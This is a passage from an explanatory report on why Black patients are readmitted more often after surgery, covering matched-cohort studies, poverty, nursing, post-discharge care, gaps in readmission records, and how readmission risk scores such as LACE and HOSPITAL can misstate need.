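| Demographics and procedure | 20.2% | 4.3 | 18.2% | 3.5 |
| Demographics, procedure and illness | 23.6% | 1.0 | 21.7% | 0.0 |

In the later period, matching Black and White patients by operation made almost no difference to the gap in their chance of readmission or death, but matching them by how ill they were closed it.

But the combined outcome doesn't show the difference in deaths. In 2013–2015, after all three stages, 7.9% of the White patients died within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of the Black patients. If the combined figures include all those deaths, subtracting them leaves about 16.0% of Black patients and 13.8% of White patients who were readmitted and survived, a gap of 2.2 points. Before matching on illness, the same subtraction gives a gap of 3.5 points. Illness would then explain a little over a third of the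 readmission gap instead of all of it. This is approximate, because deaths are counted for 30 days from admission and readmissions normally for 30 days from discharge.

The higher death rate among matched White patients may reflect an imperfect match. Lasater and colleagues suggest that surgeons may be less likely to operate on a Black patient than on an equally ill White patient. If so, Black patients who have surgery are healthier than White patients with the same diagnosis codes, and matching on those codes makes Black patients' results look better than a fair comparison would.

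An earlier tapered-matching study by Silber and colleagues reported readmissions separately rather than as part of a combined outcome. It covered 18,861 Black Medicare patients who had general surgery in six states. When the researchers matched them to White patients on age, sex, year, state and exact operation, 15.0% of the Black patients and 12.5% of the White patients were readmitted. The difference was small after they also matched on illness before surgery, and there was no significant difference when they chose White patients from the same hospitals.

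That is better evidence that illness explains most of the gap after general surgery, and it agrees with the 2026 abdominal study, which found no gap after adjustment. But recorded differences in illness explained none of the gap after joint replacement in *Reducing Hospital Readmission Disparities of Older Black and White Adults* (2016), which covered 106,848 patients aged 65 or over who had planned hip or knee replacements in the same four states as Lasater and colleagues' study. Unplanned readmission rates were 7.5% for Black patients and 5.6% for White patients. The odds ratio was about 1.37 before adjustment for patient and hospital factors and 1.40 after. Surgeons can turn away or postpone patients who are too ill for a planned joint replacement, which may leave less difference in illness between the groups.

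### How much poverty explains

Lasater and colleagues chose not to match patients on poverty because it is closely tied to race in the United States. Even after the match on illness, 37.4% of the Black patients in 2013–2015 were eligible for both Medicare and Medicaid, compared with 14.8% of the White patients. Poverty could therefore be one source of the 2.2-point gap that may remain.

Poverty could contribute more to the readmission gap after some operations than others because the difference in poverty between Black and White patients varies by operation. In general surgery in 2004–2006, before any matching, 38.8% of Black patients and 9.3% of White patients were eligible for both Medicare and Medicaid. The corresponding figures in *Hospital Quality and Racial Differences in Outcomes After Genitourinary Cancer Surgery* were 19.1% and 5.5%. In the four-state colectomy data, the readmission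 rate was about 7 percentage points higher for patients with Medicaid than for those with private insurance. At that rate, the difference in coverage of nearly 30 points in general surgery would produce a readmission gap of about 2 points, and the difference of about 14 points in the cancer operations would produce a gap of about 1 point. Much of this effect overlaps with that of illness, however, since people with Medicaid are often sicker.

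Karen Lasater, who led the joint-replacement research, described a more direct test in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Black patients readmission rates are higher Could nursing help*. Her team first adjusted for the same illnesses as CMS does and found a 40% higher readmission rate for Black patients. When the team also adjusted for patients' socioeconomic status and their hospitals' finances, the figure fell to 30%, so these factors explained about a quarter of the excess.

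Studies of patients who did not have surgery also suggest that illness, poverty and the hospital don't explain the whole gap. Downing and colleagues compared patients from richer and poorer ZIP codes at the same hospitals and found differences of only 0.7 to 1.2 points, none of them statistically significant. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in 30-Day Hospital Readmissions Among US Adults* examined people with diabetes who had commercial insurance or Medicare Advantage, and found that Black patients were still more likely to return after adjustment for income, illness and hospital. Both results may understate the role of poverty, because ZIP codes are a crude measure and income doesn't measure savings, housing or whether a relative can take a week off work. These measures also miss care after discharge, which can differ between patients with the same income.

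### Nurse staffing

Nurse staffing is a hospital feature that might affect readmissions and that managers can change. In the joint-replacement study, each additional patient per nurse was associated with 8% higher odds of readmission for White patients and 15% higher odds for Black patients. Starting from the average rates, two more patients per nurse would raise the White rate from 5.6% to about 6.5% and the Black rate from 7.5% to about 9.7%, widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.2 percentage points.

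This would make staffing a cause of the gap within hospitals as well as between them. Busy nurses may have less time to teach patients wound care, which may do more harm to patients with less help at home. But the two estimates are close (the confidence intervals are 1.01 to 1.15 for White patients and 1.08 to 1.22 for Black patients), and hospitals with more nurses may be better in other ways. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the study found a correlation and did not prove that staffing caused the difference.

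In general surgery, better nursing seems to have helped Black and White patients about equally. Lasater and colleagues ranked hospitals on four measures from nurse surveys: patients per nurse, the share of nursing staff who were registered nurses, the share of nurses with a bachelor's degree, and the working environment. In the fully matched sample from both periods, the odds of readmission or death were 0.86 times as high at the best third of hospitals as at the worst third (confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00). The benefit was slightly larger for Black patients, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Adjusting for nursing barely changed the odds ratio between Black and White patients, from 1.04 to 1.05. Better nursing might therefore prevent readmissions without narrowing the gap much.

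Better nursing could narrow the gap a little if Black patients more often have surgery where nursing is worse. *Poorer nurse staffing in Black-serving hospitals* found that nurses at hospitals with more Black patients each cared for more patients, after adjustment for the type of unit and hospital. The differences were small, and the paper does not measure their effect on patients' outcomes.

### What to adjust for

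The matched studies make the gap look like mainly a matter of illness. Whether that counts as explaining it is in dispute.

Suppose two women have the same kind of bowel tumour. One has a regular doctor, who finds it early and books an operation. The other has none and arrives at hospital months later with a blocked bowel, underweight and needing emergency surgery. If she is later readmitted, the delay is part of the reason. A study that compares her only with other underweight emergency patients removes the effect of the delay from the result.

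If Black patients are more often seriously ill when they have surgery because of poverty or poor access to care, adjusting for illness hides one of the main ways in which disadvantage leads to readmission. Adjusting for poverty has the same effect, as does comparing patients only within the same hospital when segregation affects where people have surgery. In Lasater and colleagues' earlier period, 47% of Black patients and 38% of White patients were emergency admissions. The researchers attribute such differences in health to the cumulative effects of discrimination in education, housing, jobs and health care. On this view, the 3.3-point gap after matching on demographics is the better measure of inequality in 2013–2015, and the disappearance of the gap at the last stage of matching shows how the inequality came about.

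The case for adjustment is strongest when the aim is to judge hospitals. A surgeon who meets the second woman in the emergency department did not cause the delay. In the 2013–2015 data, the White comparison group's rate of readmission or death rose from 18.2% to 21.7% when the group was chosen to be as ill as the Black patients. Without adjustment, a hospital that treated only patients this ill would look 3.5 points worse than one with typical White patients, even if its care were identical. Blaming hospitals for their patients' illness could misdirect money and effort. Silber and colleagues concluded that reducing the gap requires improving Black patients' health before surgery.

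These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. It makes sense to adjust for little beyond age and sex when measuring how much more often Black patients are readmitted. Judging whether a hospital did its job also requires adjusting for how ill patients were on arrival, but not for complications the hospital may have caused. Publishing every stage of adjustment, as the tapered studies do, lets readers see both results.

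Poverty is harder to classify. Hospitals can't raise a patient's income, which is a reason to adjust for poverty. But they can arrange home visits or check that patients can afford their medicine, and adjusting for poverty lowers the standard hospitals have to meet for poor patients. CMS also has to decide whether to adjust for poverty when it sets penalties.

All of these studies include only patients who had surgery. A Black patient who is never referred, or whom a surgeon turns down because she seems too frail, is missing from the readmission figures, and no choice of adjustment can correct for her absence.

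## What happens after discharge and what the readmission record misses

Illness, poverty and the choice of hospital affect a patient's risk before she goes home, but many of the problems that bring surgical patients back develop afterwards. Mrs Ellis, the invented patient who returned with an abscess 11 days after leaving hospital, might have avoided her second stay if a visiting nurse had noticed a slight fever in the first week and called the surgeon to treat the infection early. Without a nurse, she would have had to notice the fever herself, decide that it mattered, get an appointment and find a ride. A delay at any step would have given the infection time to spread.

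Only inpatient stays count as readmissions. Two groups of patients can differ in how often serious problems develop at home, and also in how often those problems lead to an inpatient stay.

### Care after discharge

Some patients go home with no further services. Others get home health care (visits from a nurse or therapist) or move to a nursing or rehabilitation facility. *Did COVID-19 Have a Disparate Impact on Home Health Use in Medicare?* (Koenig, 2022) reports that 56.5% of Black patients and 52.8% of other patients left hospital without any of these services in 2017–2019. These figures cover Medicare patients hospitalized for any reason, not just surgery, and do not adjust for how much help each patient needed.

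A study of 14,684 Medicare patients at 31 hospitals, also not limited to surgery, did account for need. Nurses referred 22% of Black patients and 27% of White patients to home health care, according to the University of Michigan's *Black patients less likely to get referral for home health care*. Black patients were more likely to live alone and had more chronic conditions, yet nurses rated them as equally ready to leave. A Black patient had to be considerably less ready for discharge than a White patient to have the same chance of a referral. Olga Yakusheva, who led the study, said the data do not show why. Black patients may turn down home care more often because they trust the health system less, or nurses may misunderstand what they need.

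Patients can also miss care that staff have recommended. In *Racial Disparities in Discharge to Post-Acute Care Facilities*, Meltzer, Martinez and colleagues studied adults hospitalized for acute medical illness. Staff recommended a post-acute care facility about equally often for Black and other patients, but Black patients were less likely to go to one when staff recommended it.

After joint replacement, the pattern is almost the reverse. *Association of Race/Ethnicity With Hospital Discharge Disposition After Elective Total Knee Arthroplasty* (Singh, Kallan and colleagues, 2019) examined 107,768 knee replacements in Pennsylvania. Among patients aged 65 or over, Black patients were about three times as likely as similar White patients to go to a nursing facility rather than home without services. *Race, Discharge Disposition, and Readmissions After Elective Hip Replacement* found a similar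 difference after hip replacement in the same state. Patients who went to a facility or had home health care were also more likely to return to hospital within 90 days than those who went home without services. Hospitals tend to arrange this extra care for frailer patients and those with nobody at home, so the higher return rate doesn't mean that the care harmed them.

Singh and colleagues found no racial difference in 90-day readmission among patients aged 65 or over, but they adjusted for where patients went after discharge. If nursing facilities raise the risk of readmission, this adjustment would hide one way Black patients could be readmitted more often.

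There is less evidence on follow-up visits. In *Emergency department returns and early follow-up visits after heart failure hospitalization*, a study of medical patients, Black patients were 24% less likely than White patients to have an early visit. After adjustment the difference was 5%, which could be due to chance. *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in Lung Cancer Surgery Outcomes in the USA* found no significant racial difference in total outpatient visits after surgery or in readmissions. Only 62 of its 645 patients were Black, so one more readmission among them would raise their rate by 1.6 percentage points, and the study could easily have missed a 2-point gap in readmissions.

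### Why patients return

Bergstein and colleagues' registry of orthopaedic surgery covers adults of all ages and shows which complications lead to readmission. The odds ratios below compare Black with White patients, adjusted for age, weight, diabetes, smoking and type of surgery.

| Reason for readmission | Black patients | White patients | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clot in the lungs | 0.20% | 0.13% | 1.64 |
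| Wound reopening | 0.14% | 0.08% | 1.45 |
| Deep infection of the incision | 0.19% | 0.13% | 1.25 |
| Infection beneath the incision, in an organ or body space | 0.13% | 0.14% | 0.78 |
| Superficial infection of the incision | 0.13% | 0.16% | 0.73 |

Black patients returned more often with deep infections of the incision and less often with superficial ones. Later treatment could produce this pattern, because an untreated superficial infection can spread deeper. But the comparison doesn't show when each infection began, and Black patients' lower rate of infection in organs and body spaces doesn't fit this explanation well.

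These complications also explain little of the overall gap. Together with pneumonia and sepsis, the other two causes that Bergstein and colleagues compared, they account for 23% of readmissions in each racial group and only about 0.07 of the crude gap of 0.3 percentage points. The rest comes from other diagnoses, each too rare to compare by race.

### How many readmissions are preventable

*Assessment of Potentially Preventable Hospital Readmissions After Major Surgery* (Brown, Montgomery and colleagues, 2021) estimated how many readmissions better outpatient care might prevent. The study used 2017 records for patients with all kinds of insurance who had one of nine operations, including bypass surgery, bowel surgery and joint replacement. A readmission counted as potentially preventable if its main diagnosis was on a federal list of conditions for which good outpatient care can often prevent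 a hospital stay. The researchers also counted superficial wound infection, acute kidney injury and pneumonia caused by inhaling food or fluid.

By this definition, 14.2% of readmissions within 30 days and 17.8% of those within 90 days were potentially preventable. Heart failure accounted for about a third of the 90-day group and kidney injury for more than a fifth.

The diagnosis code alone determined whether a readmission counted as preventable, without any review of the patient's care. A readmission for heart failure that worsened despite weekly visits would count, but one for a wound that reopened because nobody could change the dressing would not. The definition omits all three complications that were more common among Black orthopaedic patients (lung clots, reopened wounds and deep infections). The researchers called the definition "purposely conservative", and the true share of preventable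 readmissions could well be higher.

Brown and colleagues compared patients by income and insurance, but not by race. Potentially preventable causes made up 19.3% of 90-day readmissions among patients from the poorest quarter of ZIP codes and 15.6% among those from the richest. These shares allow a rough estimate of how much prevention could narrow the national gap after major surgery, where 14.8% of Black patients and 12.8% of White patients were readmitted within 30 days. Preventing 14.2% of readmissions in each group would reduce the gap from 2 percentage points to 1.7. Under the generous assumption that Black patients had the preventable share of the poorest areas and White patients that of the richest, preventing all of those readmissions would still leave about 1.1 points, more than half the gap.

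### Returning to a different hospital

Many surgical patients go to a different hospital when something goes wrong after discharge. *Care fragmentation in the postdischarge period* (2015) followed 93,062 Medicare patients who returned to a hospital within 30 days of one of six major operations, and 25% of them went to a different hospital from the one where they had surgery. These patients lived an average of 20.7 miles from the original hospital, compared with 7.4 miles for those who went back to it. In *The Unfinished Journey After Major Surgery*, Ejaz, Alizai and colleagues (2026) found that 20.9% of returning patients went to a different hospital, among adults with all kinds of insurance. Their database cannot follow patients across state lines, so it misses some returns.

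Readmission to a different hospital may be dangerous. In the Medicare study, patients who went to a different hospital had odds of dying 1.48 times as high as those who returned to the original one (confidence interval 1.24 to 1.78), even when both hospitals were equally far from home. But *Readmission destination following cardiac surgery and its association with mortality outcomes* found almost no difference in 30-day deaths, with an odds ratio of 1.03 (confidence interval 0.75 to 1.41). The two intervals overlap, so the results are less contradictory than they look.

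It is unclear whether Black or White patients are more likely to be readmitted to a different hospital. Ejaz and colleagues did not include race in their analysis. ECRI's *Care Fragmentation during Postoperative Readmissions May Be Associated with Higher Mortality* (2019) reports that, in a review of 23 studies, the most consistent predictor was living in a rural area or far from the hospital. Lower income was another predictor. Distance may affect White patients more if they more often live in rural areas, while low income would affect Black patients more.

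Readmissions to other hospitals matter most for hospitals that rely on their own records, which miss them. If 25% of readmitted patients in each group went elsewhere, the national rates of 14.8% for Black patients and 12.8% for White patients would appear as 11.1% and 9.6%. If the share were instead 30% for Black patients and 20% for White patients, the rates would appear as 10.4% and 10.2%, and the gap would almost vanish. If those shares were reversed, the gap would appear to be 2.9 points. Medicare claims avoid most of this problem because they cover hospitals across the country.

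### Emergency visits and observation stays

A patient can also return to hospital without being admitted. Keith Kocher and colleagues studied six operations and found that 17.3% of Medicare patients visited an emergency department within 30 days of discharge, according to The Incidental Economist's *Emergency department visits after surgery*. Some of those visits led to an admission, but in many cases the patient went home. Wong, Roth and Sokas (2021) note in *Preventable Emergency Department Visits After Colorectal Surgery* that many databases used to improve surgical care do not record emergency visits.

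After major surgery, Black patients seem more likely than White patients to visit an emergency department and be sent home. *Evaluation of Emergency Department Treat-and-Release Encounters after Major Gastrointestinal Surgery* covers 51,527 patients who had planned cancer operations in New York, Maryland and Florida. Within 30 days of discharge, 7.9% had such a visit, and the odds were 1.24 times as high for Black patients as for White patients (confidence interval 1.12 to 1.37). If the rate for White patients was about 8%, the gap was about 1.7 percentage points, nearly as large as the national readmission gap after major surgery.

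The racial difference in emergency visits was larger in *Evaluating the Impact of a Preoperative Risk Management Program*, a study of joint replacement. The estimated chance of an emergency visit within 90 days was 28% for Black patients and 16% for White patients, but their readmissions did not differ significantly. Someone looking only at readmissions would have concluded that the two groups recovered about equally well.

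A patient who goes to the emergency department and isn't admitted may not have needed a hospital bed. After the cancer operations, the most common reasons for these visits were pain, trouble with a device or stoma (an opening in the abdomen for waste), and wound complaints. Emergency staff may have treated many of these problems properly. Still, a patient with a regular nurse or an easy way to reach the surgeon might not have needed to go.

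Observation stays are harder to distinguish from readmissions. A patient under observation may spend a night or two in a hospital bed while doctors decide whether to admit her, but the hospital bills the stay as outpatient care. *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program and Observation Hospitalizations* (2021) explains that Medicare's penalty program doesn't count these stays as readmissions.

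Wright, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence of Racial and Geographic Disparities*, compared observation with inpatient stays of up to two days among traditional Medicare patients of all kinds. At the same hospital, Black patients were 3.9 percentage points more likely than White patients to be under observation. Nationally, the difference was only 0.5 points because Black patients more often went to hospitals that made little use of observation.

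Placing returning patients under observation instead of readmitting them probably has a small effect on the racial gap in surgical readmissions. If 15 of 100 Black patients returned needing a bed, all for short stays, moving an extra 3.9% of those returns to observation would remove about 0.6 readmissions from the record. Many surgical returns last longer than two days, so the real effect is likely even smaller.

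Readmission counts can understate differences between insurance groups in how often patients return to the hospital after surgery, because they leave out emergency visits and observation stays. Jacobs, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Insurance Type With Inpatient Surgical 30-Day Readmissions*, studied 6,129 operations at a San Antonio hospital that serves many poor patients. Compared with privately insured patients, those with Medicaid or no insurance had 1.35 times the adjusted odds of readmission, but 1.71 times the odds of an emergency visit or observation stay. Only 6% of the patients were Black, so the study can't show whether readmission counts also understate racial differences.

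### Deaths and care that patients never seek

Statisticians call death a competing outcome, because a patient who dies at home can no longer be readmitted. Studies handle these deaths differently. Jacobs and colleagues excluded patients who died within 30 days of discharge without being readmitted, while Lasater and colleagues combined death and readmission into one outcome. Other studies count patients who died at home as not readmitted.

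Racial differences in death rates after surgery depend on sex and on whether the operation was planned. *Inequities in surgical outcomes by race and sex in the United States* (Ly, Blegen and colleagues, 2023) covers eight types of operation in 1.87 million traditional Medicare patients. After planned surgery, the adjusted 30-day death rate was 1.30% for Black men, 0.85% for White men, and about 0.8% for both Black and White women. After urgent or emergency surgery, Black and White men had similar death rates, and Black women had a lower rate than White women (5.3% compared with 6.1%).

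These figures count from the day of the operation and include deaths before discharge, so they overstate how many deaths could have prevented a readmission. Even if all the extra deaths among Black men after planned surgery happened at home, and all those men would otherwise have returned to hospital, the recorded readmission gap would be too small by less than half a percentage point. After emergency surgery, deaths are more likely to prevent readmissions among White women. Death without readmission is also fairly rare over a longer period. *National Estimates of Short- and Longer-Term Hospital Readmissions After Major Surgery* found that 2.3% of older adults died without a readmission in the 180 days after major surgery, while 27.6% had at least one readmission.

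Patients who stay home with a serious problem are the hardest to count. Someone with a fever may stay home because she worries about the bill, has no way to get to the hospital, or distrusts the staff there. If she recovers, her claims look the same as those of a patient who never fell ill. Measuring racial differences in how often this happens would require asking patients about their symptoms after discharge.

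### When records and need diverge

Suppose two groups each have 100 patients, and 20 in each group develop a serious problem after discharge that needs inpatient care. Of those 20, 18 are readmitted in the first group and 14 in the second. Of the second group's other six, emergency departments send two home, one has an observation stay, one dies before reaching a hospital, one never seeks care, and one goes to a hospital the data don't cover. The recorded readmission rates are 18% and 14%, so the second group appears to be doing better, although the same number of patients needed inpatient care in both.

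Now suppose the second group also gets poorer follow-up care, and the number of patients with a serious problem rises from 20 to 25. If 70% of them are still readmitted, that makes 17.5 readmissions, or about 18.

| Per 100 patients | First group | Second group, equal need | Second group, poorer follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious problem after discharge | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Recorded readmissions | 18 | 14 | 18 |
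| Serious problem but no recorded readmission | 2 | 6 | 7 |

The second group has five more patients with a serious problem, but no gap appears in the readmission record because it also misses five more patients in that group. Adjusting for age or illness wouldn't reveal the difference, because the adjusted figures use the same readmission count.

The same arithmetic can make a real gap look smaller than it is. If 90% of White patients and 85% of Black patients who needed inpatient care after major surgery were readmitted, the national readmission rates of 12.8% and 14.8% would imply that 14.2% of White patients and 17.4% of Black patients needed it, a gap of 3.2 percentage points instead of 2. The 90% and 85% are invented, and no study of surgical patients has measured the real figures.

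Readmission records can also exaggerate a difference in need. A doctor may admit a patient with a mild infection because she lives alone and has no way to get back if it worsens, but send home a patient with the same infection whose daughter can watch her. Suppose two groups of 100 patients each include 20 with serious problems, and 18 of those 20 are readmitted in each group. If three patients in the second group were also admitted for mild infections because they lacked help at home, the readmission rates would be 18% and 21% despite equal need. Evidence on emergency visits suggests that readmission counts miss more of Black patients' problems than White patients', but it can't rule out that some extra readmissions reflect a lack of help at home rather than worse complications.

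## How a model learns a risk score from these records

To build a readmission model, developers start with a table of past discharges. Each row is one hospital stay, such as Mrs Ellis's colon operation. The columns describe the patient and the stay, except the last, which holds the label. The label is 1 if the records show a readmission within 30 days and 0 if they don't.

### From a table to a score

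Developers first choose the label, which is the outcome the model will predict. For the widely used LACE index, the label was death or unplanned readmission within 30 days of discharge (van Walraven, Dhalla and colleagues, 2010, *Derivation and validation of an index to predict early death*). The researchers contacted patients, or someone close to them, a month after discharge so they could also learn about readmissions to other hospitals.

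The LACE team collected 48 facts about each of 4,812 medical and surgical patients at 11 hospitals in Ontario, Canada. Bypass surgery and joint replacement were the most common procedures, but the patients were not on Medicare and their average age was 61. The researchers built the model on half of the patients and tested it on the other half. They kept a fact as an input only if it still helped predict death or return to hospital once the other inputs were in the model, which left four. Living alone was not one of the four; 24.4% of the patients who died or returned lived alone, compared with 23.3% of the rest.

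A computer then fits the weights. LACE and several other well-known readmission models use logistic regression, which converts the inputs into a risk between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is an input, each b is a weight, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Suppose the only input is x₁, which is 1 for an emergency operation and 0 for a planned one. If 8% of patients return after planned operations and 14% after emergencies, the best-fitting weights are b₀ = −2.44 and b₁ = 0.63, because these reproduce both rates exactly. With many inputs, no set of weights reproduces every group's rate exactly, so the computer adjusts the weights to make the outcomes in the last column as probable as possible.

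The last choice is the threshold. A low threshold catches more of the patients who will return but also sends nurses to more patients who would have been fine. A false negative is a patient who returns after being rated low-risk, and a false positive is a patient rated high-risk who does not return.

### Two patients under LACE

Hospitals wanted a score that staff could add up, so van Walraven and colleagues turned the four weights into points by dividing each by the smallest and rounding. The smallest weight was 0.19, for each step on a scale of other illnesses. An emergency admission had a weight of 0.61, which is 3.2 times as large, so it adds 3 points.

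Mrs Grant and Mrs Lowe, two invented patients, both have diabetes. Over six months each has three bouts of the same stomach pain. Mrs Grant's family doctor sees her the same day each time. Mrs Lowe has no regular doctor, so she goes to the emergency department. Later, both women arrive at hospital with a blocked bowel, have emergency surgery and go home after eight days.

| Item | Points | Mrs Grant | Mrs Lowe |
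|---|---|---|---|
| L: length of stay | Under 1 day 0; 1 day 1; 2 days 2; 3 days 3; 4–6 days 4; 7–13 days 5; 14 days or more 7 | 5 | 5 |
| A: acute (emergency) admission | No 0; yes 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C: other illnesses, by total on the illness scale | 0 to 3, the same number of points; 4 or more, 5 points | 1 | 1 |
| E: emergency visits in the six months before admission | 0 to 3, the same number of points; 4 or more, 4 points | 0 | 3 |
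| Total | 0 to 19 | 9 | 12 |
| Expected risk of death or unplanned readmission | 2.0% to 43.7% | 10.3% | 17.0% |

On the illness scale, diabetes without complications, a past heart attack, a stroke, and narrowed leg arteries count 1 point each. Heart failure, chronic lung disease, mild liver disease, and cancer count 2 each. Dementia and connective tissue disease count 3 each, serious liver disease and HIV count 4 each, and cancer that has spread counts 6. The published risks fit the logistic formula with z equal to about −3.89 plus 0.19 for each LACE point, so each extra LACE point multiplies the odds by about 1.21.

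Hospitals often use a score of about 10 as the threshold, so Mrs Lowe would get the follow-up calls and Mrs Grant would not, although they have been equally ill. A third woman would score the same as Mrs Grant if she had the same pain but stayed home each time because she feared the bill.

Mrs Lowe's higher score may still be a good forecast. If she has no doctor to look at her wound, she may well be more likely to be readmitted. But the score's weight on emergency visits comes from Ontario patients, 95% of whom had a regular doctor. For them, an emergency visit may have been a stronger sign of illness than it is for Americans who have nowhere else to go.

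LACE is only moderately good at distinguishing patients who will be readmitted from those who won't. Among a million other Ontario patients, it had an AUC of 0.68, meaning that a randomly chosen patient who returned had a 68% chance of having a higher score than one who didn't, where 50% is guessing. The risks it predicts can also be wrong elsewhere. *Heart Failure Readmission Prevention Strategies*, a review about medical patients, puts the readmission rate above 25% for scores of 10 or more. In Ontario, the expected risk was 12.2% at a score of 10 and passed 25% only at 15. The review also warns that LACE may underestimate risk in older people because it omits social support, memory problems and nutrition.

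### HOSPITAL and machine learning

The HOSPITAL score assigns points for seven items, up to a maximum of 13. Low hemoglobin (a sign of anemia), low sodium, any procedure during the stay and an urgent admission each add 1 point. Discharge from a cancer ward and a stay of at least five days each add 2. Two to five admissions in the past year add 2 points, and more than five add 5.

*International Validity of the “HOSPITAL” Score to Predict 30-day Potentially Avoidable Readmissions* (Donzé, Williams and colleagues, 2016) tested the score on 117,065 discharges of medical patients in four countries and found an AUC of 0.72. Among patients with 0 to 4 points, 5.8% had a potentially avoidable readmission, compared with 22.8% of those with 7 or more. The label covered only returns to the same hospital, and an algorithm used diagnosis codes to classify which of those were avoidable.

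Donzé and colleagues caution that the score may not work for surgical patients. One reason is that every surgical patient gets the point for having a procedure, so that point doesn't help distinguish between them. *Simplification of the HOSPITAL score for predicting 30-day readmissions* describes a later version, also for medical patients, that drops the procedure item. HOSPITAL doesn't count emergency visits, so Mrs Grant and Mrs Lowe would each get 4 points, plus the same additions for any abnormal blood results.

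Newer models use more inputs and more flexible methods. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (Adisa, 2026) used 415,231 admissions of all kinds to a Boston hospital, about half of them covered by Medicare. Its models had 26 inputs, including race. The most accurate model combined 300 small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Its AUC was 0.696, only slightly higher than the 0.675 that logistic regression, a much simpler model, reached on the same data. LACE had AUCs of 0.60 to 0.68 in other studies.

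In a second tree model, the number of admissions in the previous year influenced the scores about four times as much as any other input. Adisa set its threshold at a risk of 22.85%, using a rule that balances missing patients who return against flagging patients who don't. At that threshold the model caught 61% of the patients who returned, but only 29% of those it flagged returned. These figures imply that it flagged nearly four in ten patients.

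### Real differences in risk

A model can give Black patients higher scores simply because more of them will return. In the New York study of six major operations, emergency surgery was 10 percentage points more common among Black patients than among White patients in traditional Medicare. LACE adds 3 points for an emergency, so this difference alone would raise Black patients' average score by 0.3 points, which corresponds to about 6% higher odds of readmission.

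If emergency surgery raises the risk by that much, the higher scores are correct, and Black patients will get more follow-up calls. The model reproduces an existing gap. Forcing the average scores to be equal would hide the difference and take calls away from patients who need them.

### Labels that misstate need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known case of a misleading label, which is cost, in a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illness. The study, reprinted in full in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, covers 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. They were primary care patients, not surgical patients, and only 29% had Medicare.

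The model was trained to predict a patient's total medical cost for a year (the label) from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, the cost was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. Agreement between a score and the later outcome is called calibration.

The same score was a poor measure of illness. The health system automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for the program. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The reason was that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because they had more trouble getting care or trusted providers less.

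To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained new models on the same kind of inputs but with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of those with the top 3% of risk scores when the label was total cost, and almost double that, 26.7%, when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The share fell in between when the label was avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays. The shares differed although all the models predicted the various outcomes reasonably well.

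The company that made the model confirmed the problem in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The company worked with the researchers to combine predicted cost with predicted illness, which cut one measure of the bias by 86%. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* later presented a method that can detect the distorted label in a sample of 1,024 patients.

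A readmission label may err in the other direction. Black patients in the 2019 study had fewer outpatient visits than White patients and spent less on specialists and other planned care, but they had more emergency visits (0.35 a year compared with 0.19) and more hospital stays (0.13 compared with 0.09). Readmissions are also urgent care, which people often need because earlier care failed or never happened. Black Medicare patients have a higher recorded readmission rate after major surgery, so a model calibrated to those records would give them higher scores on average.

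However, a higher recorded rate doesn't prove that the label overstates need. In the 2019 data, Black patients had a higher average cost than White patients, at $8,442 compared with $7,540, but they were also much sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2. Cost understated Black patients' needs because spending per condition was about $4,400 for them and $6,300 for White patients.

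Whether a model overstates or understates a group's risk depends on how that group's recorded readmissions compare with its medical need. If doctors readmit more patients with mild infections from one group because those patients have nobody at home to help them, a model will overstate that group's risk of serious complications.

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) emphasises the risk that readmission records understate patients' need for care, because patients who face barriers to care may not reach a hospital bed. After surgery, the records may also overstate medical need, because patients may be readmitted for lack of help at home, and the two errors may partly cancel out. Whether those admissions mislead a hospital depends on what it can offer. They would mislead a hospital that is deciding whose wound a nurse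 should check, but a hospital that can arrange help at home would want to predict them.

### Missing diagnoses, tests and visits

Even with a perfect label, a model's risk scores can be wrong for patients whose records are incomplete. A patient with undiagnosed heart failure, for example, misses 2 points on LACE's illness scale. If her total is 9 instead of 11, her expected risk falls from 14.4% to 10.3%, and she drops below the usual threshold. Wang and colleagues note that hospitals differ in how intensively they test for and code illnesses, so patients at hospitals that do less of both can look healthier than they are.

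Missing blood tests have a similar effect. Donzé and colleagues had no hemoglobin result for 5.9% of discharges. They assumed hemoglobin was normal in those cases and gave no point. Mrs Lowe has 4 points on the HOSPITAL score before her blood results are counted, which makes her low-risk. A low hemoglobin result would add a point and make her intermediate-risk, but she can get that point only if somebody orders the test.

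Medication data can change meaning when a hospital adopts a model built elsewhere. Electronic health records list every prescription a doctor writes, but claims data list only those that patients fill. Wang and colleagues point out that Black patients fill a smaller share of their prescriptions. If a model is trained on claims and then run on health records, the two sets of medication data may therefore measure different things, and the mismatch will be larger for Black patients.

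Of these inputs, earlier hospital use affects the scores most. Care at several hospitals that don't share records can make a patient's history look short and lower her score. Using the emergency department for routine problems can raise it. Black patients are probably more exposed to both errors, so the net effect could raise or lower their scores and may differ between hospitals.

### Too few Black patients in the training data

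Fitting the weights reduces errors across the whole table, so the largest group has the most influence. Suppose 1,000 training patients each made three emergency visits before surgery. Of the 900 White patients, 20% are readmitted. Of the 100 Black patients, 14% are readmitted, because more of their visits were for routine problems. A model that knows only the number of visits gives them all a risk of 19.4%, which is 5.4 percentage points too high for Black patients but only 0.6 points too low for White patients.

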